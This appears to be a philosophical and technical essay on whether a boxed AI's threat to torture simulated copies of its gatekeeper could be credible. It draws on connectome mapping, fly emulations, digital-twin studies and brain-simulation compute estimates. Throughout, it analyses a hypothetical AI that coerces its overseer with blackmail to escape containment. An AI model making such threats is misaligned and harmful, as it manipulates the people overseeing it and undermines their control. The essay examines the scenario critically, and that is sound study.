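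Aaronson thinks that perfect prediction, by contrast, would require a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you. In Newcomb's paradox, a Predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it has foreseen that you will take that box alone and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, and the Predictor would have to foresee choices of every such kind reliably. If it did this by simulating you, you could wonder whether you were the simulation, as Dave does. But this argument treats a perfect match in behaviour as enough to make a second person, which Kanai and Ma's lookup table calls into question. And a threatener that only wants to know whether Dave will probably give in doesn't need near-perfect prediction.

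However, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Nonperson Predicates*, worries that an AI searching for the most accurate model of a human may unintentionally create one detailed enough to be a person. Such a model would say it was conscious, if asked, for much the same reason that the human would. The AI might try millions of these models and delete each one when it turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a model that leaves things out may still be sentient, because an element that stands for something abstract is still a working part of the computation.

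Yudkowsky therefore wants a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every computation that is a person and either 0 or 1 for any that is not. A program that gets a 0 is guaranteed to be safe to run, while one that gets a 1 may or may not be a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but be useless, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no nontrivial example.

Such a test would be easy to write for simple programs, such as a pocket calculator's. But the AI also needs approval for complicated programs that model human beings well, and those are the hardest to tell apart from people. Butnaru, commenting on LessWrong, adds that the test can't just run a program and watch, because that might create a person. Yudkowsky hopes the test would need only enough of a theory of consciousness to recognise when consciousness is absent. Even that much is disputed. A test based on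 integrated information theory could classify every program on an ordinary computer as not conscious, and anyone who accepted substrate independence would consider that test dangerous.

For Dave, a trustworthy 0 for the AI's simulations would end the threat, because he would know that none of them was a person. A 1 would leave him as unsure as before. The AI would need the opposite kind of test, one that could show a sceptic that its copies have experiences.

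### Choices that cannot be copied

Aaronson raises the separate possibility that the laws of physics might prevent anyone from making a faithful copy. He relies on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, according to which no physical process can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state. The proof considers a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The joint state of two such qubits has the coefficients α², αβ and β². Quantum states evolve linearly, so no process can turn α and β into these squares and products. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement gives one bit of information and destroys the rest.

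If a person's choices depended on quantum details, a scanner could not record those details without changing them. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to another place, but it destroys the original, so a threatener could not use it to make a second Dave.

Aaronson needs uncertainty to which nobody could assign probabilities, which Weatherson contrasts with risk. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough, because if the brain's quantum events followed known probabilities, a copy could use a random number generator with the same probabilities and be just as good. Aaronson suggests that the uncertainty might come from "freebits", qubits whose state nobody could work out even by measuring everything else in the universe, because it traces back to the universe's unknown initial state. One photon carrying such a qubit might nudge a few molecules near a sodium channel in a neuron,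 opening the channel and making the neuron fire. Other neurons could then fire in response, leading the person to decide differently.

Aaronson's suggestion doesn't require quantum states to last, so it isn't ruled out by the standard reply that brains are too warm and noisy for quantum details to matter. A brief microscopic event is enough if the brain's chaotic activity amplifies it before its effect disappears. Delicate quantum states generally survive for a few seconds at most in laboratories near absolute zero, and Aaronson agrees that they should vanish almost at once in the "hot, wet environment of the brain". He uses this to argue that the brain is not a quantum computer. Standard models of neurons already treat the opening of sodium channels as random, and neuroscientists have said that they don't know whether the randomness is quantum in origin.

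Noise might also average out, as the flap of a butterfly's wings hardly changes the probability of a storm next year. Aaronson thinks that brains may be different, because one neuron on the edge of firing could tip a decision that changes the rest of someone's life. He thinks the answer depends on whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that hold everything relevant to memory and thought and behave like a digital computation. Quantum details would affect these features only as random noise. If there is such a layer, a scanner could in principle copy it. Aaronson regards the question as open and says he is himself sceptical of the freebit picture.

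Even if Aaronson is right about freebits, a duplication threat might be credible. A copy with Dave's memories but different freebits might choose differently from him and still be unable to tell that it was not him. The copy would lack those memories if the uncopyable details stored them, but Aaronson says there is overwhelming evidence that the brain stores information classically.

Freebits would do more to protect Dave if nothing could have experiences without them. Aaronson speculates that there may be nothing it is like to be a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance in the far future of the universe, because it would have no freebits. If that were true of every mind without freebits, c would be zero for any copy on a digital computer. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson on free will* asks how a mind could ever tell whether it has freebits. If freebits were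 added to one of two copies of a digital mind, both copies would give the same answer when asked whether anyone could copy them, unless the addition somehow changed what that mind noticed about itself.

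## Copying a particular person from the brain

Anyone who wanted to emulate Dave would need measurements of his own brain, since a model of an average brain would not remember his life. In a 2026 review described in University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that the accuracy of such a copy depends on how much of a living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power. Researchers can measure very little of a living human brain at the level of single neurons.

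### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the living brain's activity, which they later use to estimate how its neurons behave and to check the finished model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Most of these recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, at only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to catch every electrical pulse, or spike. In people, recordings this detailed come only from hospital patients and cover tiny patches of the brain.

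After the person dies, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. At 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel), they can make out individual synapses. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

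Researchers have finished connectomes of *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. One of the newest, by Berg and colleagues, covers a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord. The cord carries the brain's commands to the legs, so researchers can now trace a path from a sense organ to a muscle within one animal. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest mapped human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

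Modellers must then work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, adjust the model until it reproduces the recordings, and connect it to a body and surroundings. They have done some of this for worms, zebrafish and flies. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report only feasibility tests, in which large clusters of graphics chips ran simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. None of those networks contained a particular person's wiring.

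Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron, from preparing the sample to correcting the trace, cost $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* connectome of 1986 and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. That total is optimistic because it uses the cost for fish neurons, and mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. For one person's map to cost a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall another 8,600-fold, to just over a cent. It fell 165-fold in about forty years, and at that pace the further drop would take about seventy years. AI could make it much faster, and the latest tracing software has already cut some important error rates tenfold or more.

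The images would also take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). Even if the best reported compression, 128-fold, worked on all of them, they would still take up at least 16 million terabytes. A full human map is at present "far beyond technical and economic feasibility", according to the University of Warwick's account.

### Scanning a living target

Mapping Dave's brain in this way would have killed him. A person might survive having a cubic millimetre of cortex removed, but mapping the synapses of a whole brain means cutting all of it into slices. Dave would therefore have died before any copy made this way could run, which contradicts the boxed AI's story that the real Dave and his copies are all hearing the same message.

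Dave can't rule out being a copy just because he doesn't remember anyone slicing his brain. If someone had killed him in his sleep to copy it, the copy would remember going to bed as usual. But the AI would gain nothing by threatening that copy, because the man who could have opened the box would be dead. Someone might instead preserve Dave's brain when he dies of old age, map it and simulate today's conversation. They would have to undo decades of learning and forgetting to recover his present state of mind, and the AI could not have done any of this five minutes ago.

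To copy a living target, a threatener would need to collect the data from outside the skull. The most ambitious plan to model the brain from such data is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University launched on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. Chan reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

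The project will use two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla MRI machine tracks blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, but its timing is poor. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents to within a millisecond, but locates their sources poorly. Neither has nearly enough resolution to show a synapse. A cubic millimetre has a million billion times the volume of a 10-nanometre voxel and, judging by the human sample, contains thousands of neurons.

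The team hopes that a model can recover some of the missing detail. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis that a model made to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will become more detailed than either recording. The institute expects the model to rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. If the hypothesis is right, this would be the most promising way to copy a living person. But the team plans to train one model on many people, so the extra detail might reflect what brains have in common and omit Dave's memories of his childhood.

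The Transmitter describes the project as building a digital twin of "the human brain", which in practice means a general model that predicts brain activity. Zhang's review uses the term more strictly, for a model that researchers build from one person's brain and keep updating with new measurements. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes another so-called twin, which predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents one that predicts the human brain's response to almost any sight or sound. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help explain how brains work. A threatener would need to reproduce the causal workings of Dave's brain, though not to explain them. A model can predict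 a scanner's readings without reproducing those workings.

Even if a future version of the Stanford method could copy individuals, Dave would probably know that someone had collected the data, because he would remember many hours in a scanner. His copies would remember them too, unless the threatener had edited their memories. If he remembers no such scans, he has good reason to doubt that any copies exist, even without first knowing that he is the original.

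### What the wiring leaves open

Suppose a threatener had a complete map of Dave's wiring. The map would show that one neuron connects to another through, say, twelve synapses, but not how strong those synapses are or how readily the second neuron fires. Research on fruit flies shows how much a modeller can do without this information.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, whose voltage rises or falls as signals arrive, leaks back towards its resting level, and triggers a spike if it crosses a threshold. When a neuron fires, it adds s × n × 0.275 millivolts to the input of each neuron it connects to, where n is the number of synapses between the two and s is +1 if the synapses excite and −1 if they inhibit. The connectome supplies n, and software estimates s from the microscope images.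 Every neuron has the same threshold, resting voltage and leak rate. Shiu's group took these values from earlier work and chose only the 0.275 themselves, so that the taste of sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the same values to a newer map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and put the network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a series of walled arenas. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, it reached only 18%. The particular wiring therefore mattered a great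 deal, but the fly also relied on a steering rule that the researchers wrote by hand. The rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right, while the network determined how strongly the odour attracted it.

The model's failures show what a connectome leaves out. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fiber triggers an emergency take-off. In the model, it failed to activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because the two communicate partly through an electrical synapse and the map records only chemical ones. In the part of the brain that stores memories of smells, any odour activated about 68% of the main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. Minnick's team brought the activity down to a realistic level by reducing one class of connection to 15% of its strength. They then let punishment weaken certain synapses, and the simulated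 fly learned to avoid an odour that accompanied the punishment. Without the reduction, punishment made the fly avoid the odour even when the two never occurred together.

The researchers could recognise these faults because biologists have spent decades finding out what particular fly neurons do. Nobody has a comparable guide to the neurons that hold Dave's memories. If a model of Dave had similar faults, so that most neurons in its cortex fired regardless of what its eyes saw, it might have no coherent experiences, rather than being a slightly different Dave. It would then not count among the matching copies.

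Recording Dave's brain activity as well as mapping his wiring would help, but very different settings can produce the same activity. Suppose a model neuron fires when its total input passes a threshold. If every synapse were twice as strong and the threshold twice as high, it would fire at exactly the same moments. Recordings of its spikes could not distinguish the two versions, yet they would respond differently if a hormone raised both thresholds by the same amount. The neuroscientist Eve Marder is known for showing that different combinations of properties can generate nearly identical rhythms in real circuits. So a model of Dave that fits every recording from a calm afternoon might still react quite differently from him to a threat of torture.

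Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that modellers need experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effects. Because such experiments are feasible in worms, fish and flies, they recommend learning the rules that link structure to function there first, then applying those rules to larger brains. If that works, a threatener might be able to infer much of what it could not measure. It does not yet work even for the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have had a map of its 302 neurons for forty years, but signals do not spread through them as the wiring predicts.

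### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that looked to many viewers like an uploaded animal. The fly follows a trail of taste to slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust from its antennae, and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined Shiu's brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back.

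In Eon's simulated fly, few signals pass from the brain to the body. More than a thousand neurons carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, but Eon used only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each should affect speed or turning. Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual system hardly influences what the simulated fly does. The fly forms no memories because the strengths of its synapses never change. Eon acknowledges these limits and writes that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

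Critics objected mainly to the word "upload". According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that the brain model only switched on routines built into the body, and that a body already programmed to walk can make almost any signal look like behaviour. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, as saying he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

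*The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, demonstrated the problem by using artificial neural networks to link a model of a worm's brain, based on the *C. elegans* connectome, to a simulated fly's body. The researchers trained these linking networks until the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so realistic walking could not show that the model reproduced a fly's brain. One reviewer suggests that the worm's circuits may still have contributed, since worms also move rhythmically. Another asks for versions with shuffled or random wiring, which would show whether the connectome mattered. Minnick's team ran that kind of control on their own fly, so their results are better evidence than Eon's video that a connectome can guide behaviour.

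### How to test an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues write that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, but researchers have begun to develop some. One test is how well a model predicts brain activity that was left out of its training data. ZAPBench, a benchmark made from recordings of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, gives models a short stretch of activity and scores their predictions of what follows. Researchers are also mapping the same fish's wiring, so later models will be able to use both the wiring and the recordings.

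The "noise floor" criterion allows for the brain's own randomness, which no model should have to predict. Suppose an animal's response to a picture is its typical response plus independent random noise with variance σ². Two recordings of the same animal's responses to that picture will then have a mean squared difference of 2σ². An emulation with the same noise variance passes if its mean squared difference from a recording is at most 2σ². To be a copy of one particular animal, it should also match that animal's recordings better than other animals' recordings do.

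The embodied Turing test looks at behaviour instead. A simulated animal passes if observers cannot distinguish how it behaves in its surroundings from how a real one does. This is much harder than walking to a banana, since the animal would also have to cope with unfamiliar situations. But the test could still pass a model whose behaviour came from training rather than from an accurate copy of the brain. The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants to compare internal activity too, both during and between tasks, and to check whether the model has a specific individual's memories. Its Brain Emulation Challenge gives researchers data from synthetic brains whose workings are fully known, so that they can see exactly where their reconstructions fail.

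To run the noise-floor test on a human copy, the modellers would need recordings of the person that they had not used to build the model. They would have to make those recordings before slicing the brain, because afterwards there would be no living person to record.

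## Modelling a person from words and behaviour

The boxed AI can read what Dave types, but it cannot scan his brain. Readers of Armstrong's story objected that a text terminal would not give the AI enough data to simulate him. One doubted that even a superintelligent machine could extrapolate so much from so little data. Another replied that the AI might make the simulations after taking over the world.

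That reply has a drawback for the AI. If only Dave can let it out, it will get the extra data only if he gives in. Accurate copies of him would then mostly give in too, so the AI would have hardly any refusals to punish. To threaten copies who refuse, the AI has to build them from what it can learn inside the box.

### How much a terminal can carry

Suppose Dave types for three hours at 40 words a minute, producing 7,200 words. At six characters per word, including the space, and the usual 8 bits of storage per character, his text takes up about 350,000 bits. It contains less information than that, because English is predictable enough to compress a good deal.

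The brain's side of the comparison depends on how much a synapse can store. Bigger synapses are generally stronger, so one way to estimate this is to measure how precisely the brain controls their size. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined places in a rat's hippocampus where one neuron's output fibre connected more than once to the same branch of another neuron. Such synapses have had the same history of activity, so differences in their size indicate how imprecise the control is. The smaller the differences, the more distinct sizes a synapse can reliably take. A synapse with 16 distinct sizes, for example, would store four bits.

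If Dave has 100 trillion synapses and each stores four bits, together they hold 400 trillion bits, more than a billion times as much as his three hours of typing. He would have to type nonstop for about 400,000 years to send that much. A large archive of old messages would also fall far short. For *Who are you?*, a study of imitation, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gathered 434,085 messages from one man's conversations between 2013 and 2024. He had written 38.9% of them. If those averaged eight words each, they would contain about 65 million bits, roughly one six-millionth of what the synapses would hold.

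These figures are only a rough guide to what a copy needs. Many of Dave's synapses may make no difference in the few minutes that matter, but a copy would also need details other than synaptic strengths.

### What general knowledge can supply

The AI may already know a great deal about people, so Dave might only have to tell it how he differs from what it expects. His 350,000 bits of typing can supply at most 350,000 bits of what it doesn't know about him, so they would be enough only if its general knowledge already determined all but about a billionth of the information in his synapses.

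Identifying Dave is much easier than modelling him. Thirty-three bits of information are enough to pick out one person among eight billion, so an AI with a file on everybody might be able to work out from a short chat which file was his. The AI would then know whatever the file contained, but no such file describes a brain in detail.

General knowledge is least useful for memories of particular events. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which invents a childhood memory where an emulation would recall the real one. A model with more general information about childhoods would invent a more plausible memory, but probably still the wrong one. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect the diary model to do badly in unfamiliar situations, because it has learned patterns in the writing but not what caused them.

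Suppose ten memories cross Dave's mind while he considers the threat, and the AI can narrow each down to ten equally likely versions. Only one in ten billion of its attempted copies would then get all ten right. A million attempts would give Dave a credence of about one in 10,000 that he is a copy, by the earlier formula for copies that only sometimes match.

### Predicting a person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how much a language model can learn about someone from an interview of about two hours. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice about their life stories and their views on society. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, slightly fewer than Dave typed in three hours. A language model read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to questions from the General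 Social Survey. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

The original 2024 version of the study became known for imitations that were 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers. In the 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the interview-based imitations gave the same answer as the person 69.4% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the imitations were 87% as accurate. But always choosing the sample's most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, is right 59.3% of the time, or 75% as accurate. The interviews therefore closed only about half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

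Most of this improvement came from a small amount of talk. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The model could often use general knowledge to infer an answer the person had never given, when something else they had said made it likely. If someone mentioned being a full-time student, for example, it could guess that they had no supervisor at work.

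The interviews did not help predict choices that had real money at stake. In five economic games, the interview-based imitations missed people's choices by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was equally accurate, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Dave's decision about the box also has real stakes, so these games may be a better guide than the survey to how well the AI could predict it.

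Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested imitations on a wider range of questions. For *Twin-2K-500*, they collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering. A language model given one person's answers serves as that person's digital twin. In early tests, the twins matched people's answers 88% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, with 1 for a perfect match. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

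The table compares predictions that used different amounts of information about the person. The last two columns come from the 19 new studies.

| Information about the person | Same answer on the General Social Survey | Accuracy in the new studies | Correlation in the new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% (the most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
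| Fullest personal record | 72.8% (interview and survey) | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers would have scored 0.629 for accuracy in the new studies, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the language model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they modelled.

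### Groups and individuals

A model can describe a population well and still provide almost no information about any one member. If its predictions were shuffled so that everyone received somebody else's, the average and spread for each question would stay the same, but the predictions would no longer contain any information about the individuals. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this example to explain why group-level success is poor evidence of individual accuracy.

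Each person's answer to a question can be split into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In the data from the 19 new studies, the language model was good at predicting which questions would get higher answers on average, with a correlation of 0.774. But in all four datasets examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

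Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's deviations were unpredictable noise by looking at questions that the same people had answered twice. They found that 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variance, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

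Better models might extract more from the same records. In one dataset, a simple statistical method explained 15% of the variance in the deviations and the language model explained 5%, although the simple method could learn from other people's answers to the same question. Even 15% is far below the 61% that is stable. Training language models on human answers made the spread of their predictions more realistic in one dataset, but made them worse at predicting individuals in both datasets where the researchers tested this.

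Other results show the same contrast. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) did not learn from individual records, but it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires. Many models' predictions stayed close to what would be expected of people in general, even when their average error was low, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

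The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging for a would-be copier. Its best imitations matched the person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a generic imitation. They used a newer model than the digital twins did. They also predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, whereas the 19 new studies often asked about unfamiliar topics. The AI could try to get the same advantage by asking Dave questions similar to the choice it wanted to predict, but this would help it predict his behaviour without revealing his memories.

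### Imitating someone in conversation

How convincing an imitation seems depends on who is judging it. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes being like a particular person from merely seeming human, and argues that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse would test a clone in different ways. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, found that strangers and friends disagreed about imitations of a volunteer who had shared ten years of private messages. The judges ranked his real replies to questions against replies from several versions of a small language model. The five strangers often preferred an imitation to the real reply. The seven friends, who had known him for at least three years, ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation.

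Wellyanto and colleagues tested their imitation in live chat, giving a language model the man's archive, a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. His friends then chatted for up to ten minutes with two players, both supposedly him, about problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. They chose the AI over a human friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 games, and chose the man himself over the AI in 13 of 20. With so few games, neither result is distinguishable from chance. People also did poorly when both players were human, identifying the right person in 17 of 30 games.

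The rules kept players to a set topic so that nobody could ask "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" That kind of question would have tested the memories a copy of Dave needs. Even without such questions, one friend recognised the real Dave because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but made no use of it.

A friend can catch an imitation by comparing what it writes with their own memories of the person. A simulated person with experiences and an invented past would have no independent memories to check that past against. When it thought about its last birthday, an invented memory would come to mind and seem right.

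### Invented gatekeepers

An AI could therefore invent people instead of copying Dave. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* describes an AI that says it has created a trillion simulated beings, all with memories of their "lives" and all talking to the AI and deciding whether to open what they believe is its box. Dave might be one of them. The real gatekeeper might be a woman called Maria with a completely different past, and the AI would not need to know anything about her.

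The AI would still need to know how to make a person. A language model playing a gatekeeper might feel nothing, and nobody can yet emulate a human brain. But an AI that could make people would have much more room for error than one trying to copy Dave, because getting a memory wrong would only make a different gatekeeper.

Elga sets this possibility aside in a footnote by assuming that Dr. Evil does not believe in invented memories. He compares Dr. Evil to someone who knows they have received memories from another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. That person should believe that somebody once held the bear, but not that they did so themselves. If memories can be fabricated, the bear may never have existed.

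Elga's indifference principle applies only to predicaments that feel the same and belong to the same possible world. It does not apply to invented gatekeepers, because each comparison Dave might make fails one of these conditions. Dave and Maria remember different lives, so their predicaments do not feel the same. Being real would feel the same to Dave as being an invented man with exactly his memories, but those predicaments belong to different possible worlds, because Dave's childhood happened in only one of them.

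This difference matters because Elga treats two kinds of sceptical hypothesis differently. If Dr. Evil is really Dup, he is wrong about who and where he is, but his beliefs about what the world contains can all be true. If Dave is invented, many of his beliefs about the world are false. Elga thinks it is reasonable to give very little credence to the second kind of hypothesis, even when the evidence cannot rule it out.

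To make Dave doubt that he is real, the AI needs a broader principle that applies even when people's experiences differ, such as the one Bostrom illustrated with junk DNA. Under this principle, if a known share of a group has some trait, each member's credence that they have it should equal that share. With N invented gatekeepers and one real one, Dave's credence that he is invented would be N/(N + 1), the same as with N perfect copies.

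The result depends on which group Dave counts. A million invented gatekeepers are only about one in 8,000 of the group if he includes all eight billion people on Earth, but nearly all of it if he includes only people reading this threat. The smaller group seems more appropriate, since he knows he is reading the threat. But he also knows what he remembers, and if he includes only people with exactly his memories, he may be the only member.

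Dave can use his memories without narrowing the group to himself. In the earlier odds of N × a to b, he can let a be the chance that an invented gatekeeper would have a past like his, and b the chance that the real one would. If the AI's invented gatekeepers are as varied as real people, a and b are equal and his memories don't change the odds. But in the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If invented lives were also too uniform, an unusual past would be evidence that he was real. Suppose his past had six unrelated oddities, each ten times rarer among invented gatekeepers than among real ones. Together they would reduce odds of a million to one that he was invented to even odds. But to use this argument, he would have to know what the AI's invented gatekeepers were like.

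A deeper problem with the threat is that Dave's beliefs about the AI, including how powerful and truthful it is, also rest on his memories. If he is invented, whoever made him also made those memories. So as he becomes more convinced that he is invented, he has less reason to trust the evidence that convinced him.

Dr. Evil doesn't have this problem. One objection to the brain race is that his only reason to believe in his hundreds of brains in vats is that he remembers building them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replies that the memory is good evidence of what Dr. Evil did, whoever now has it. This reply may not apply to an invented gatekeeper, whose memories need not be evidence of what anybody did.

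This doesn't prove that Dave is real. If his memories are fabricated, then somebody can fabricate memories, even if everything he believes about the AI is wrong. The AI might also say that it gives the people it invents accurate beliefs about computers and makes up only their private lives. Dave could then trust his general knowledge while doubting his childhood, but he would have only the AI's word for it.

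Even if Dave thinks he is probably invented, he needs a reason to expect that opening the box will protect him. Let p be his credence that he is invented. If he is, let r be the chance of punishment for refusing and s the chance for complying. As before, T is the harm of the punishment to him and S the harm that surrender would do to the real gatekeeper. If he cares only about himself, complying is better when p(r − s)T is greater than (1 − p)S. When r and s are equal, complying is worse for him unless he is certain that he is invented, in which case the two choices are equally good. His maker might be testing whether gatekeepers can resist threats, and might punish the ones who open the box. The AI's message is some evidence that r is higher than s, but an invented Dave couldn't check it against trustworthy memories of his maker's past behaviour, because he would have none.

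## What one simulated person costs to run

If the AI had all the data for a copy of Dave, the computing power needed to run the copy would still depend on its level of fidelity. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model that averages the activity of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows individual molecules. The supercomputer El Capitan, at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, could easily run the first model but is far too slow for the second.

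### Counting the operations

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. If a program updates every synapse once per simulated millisecond, and each update takes ten operations, the synapses need 10¹⁴ × 1,000 × 10, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple kind in the fruit fly models, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so all 86 billion neurons add only 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at most.

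A program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each neuron fires once a second, simulating the synapses then takes 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The reduction is smaller when neurons fire often and harder to achieve with detailed neuron models, whose internal states change continuously.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found that most published estimates come from counting spikes at synapses in this way. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, mainly because people assume different numbers of synapses and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, since they would all be wrong if a spike's effect at a synapse were much more complicated than people assumed. Carlsmith also notes that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ for a spiking network seems inconsistent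 with their method. They assume 10¹⁵ synapses, which would need 10¹⁹ operations per second if each synapse took ten operations per update and was updated a thousand times a second.

### Five levels of detail

A language model that imitates Dave needs far less computing power than any other option. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters, and each is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. At one token a second, roughly Dave's typing speed, the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Its parameters take up 0.1 to 0.2 terabytes at one or two bytes each. A model that reasons at length before each reply might need a hundred times as many operations, still far fewer than an emulation needs.

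For the next two levels, Zanichelli and colleagues compare a network of simple spiking neurons with a more detailed one. The detailed network divides each neuron into five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels, and its synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million FLOP/s and 15 kilobytes in the simple network, and 4 million FLOP/s and 30 kilobytes in the detailed one. If a human neuron needs the same resources, multiplying by 86 billion gives the figures in the table.

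Some electrophysiological models divide a neuron into hundreds of compartments. The table assumes 500 and that computation rises in proportion, so this level needs a hundred times as much as the five-compartment one. The figures for molecular detail come from the neuroscientist Henry Markram's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a real-time simulation and from the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

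| Fidelity level | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model imitating the person | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.1 to 0.2 | The workings of the brain, and any memories missing from its data |
| Simple spiking neurons | 3 × 10¹⁶ (up to 10¹⁸ if every synapse updates each millisecond) | 1,300 | Ion channels, the neuron's branches, changes in synapses |
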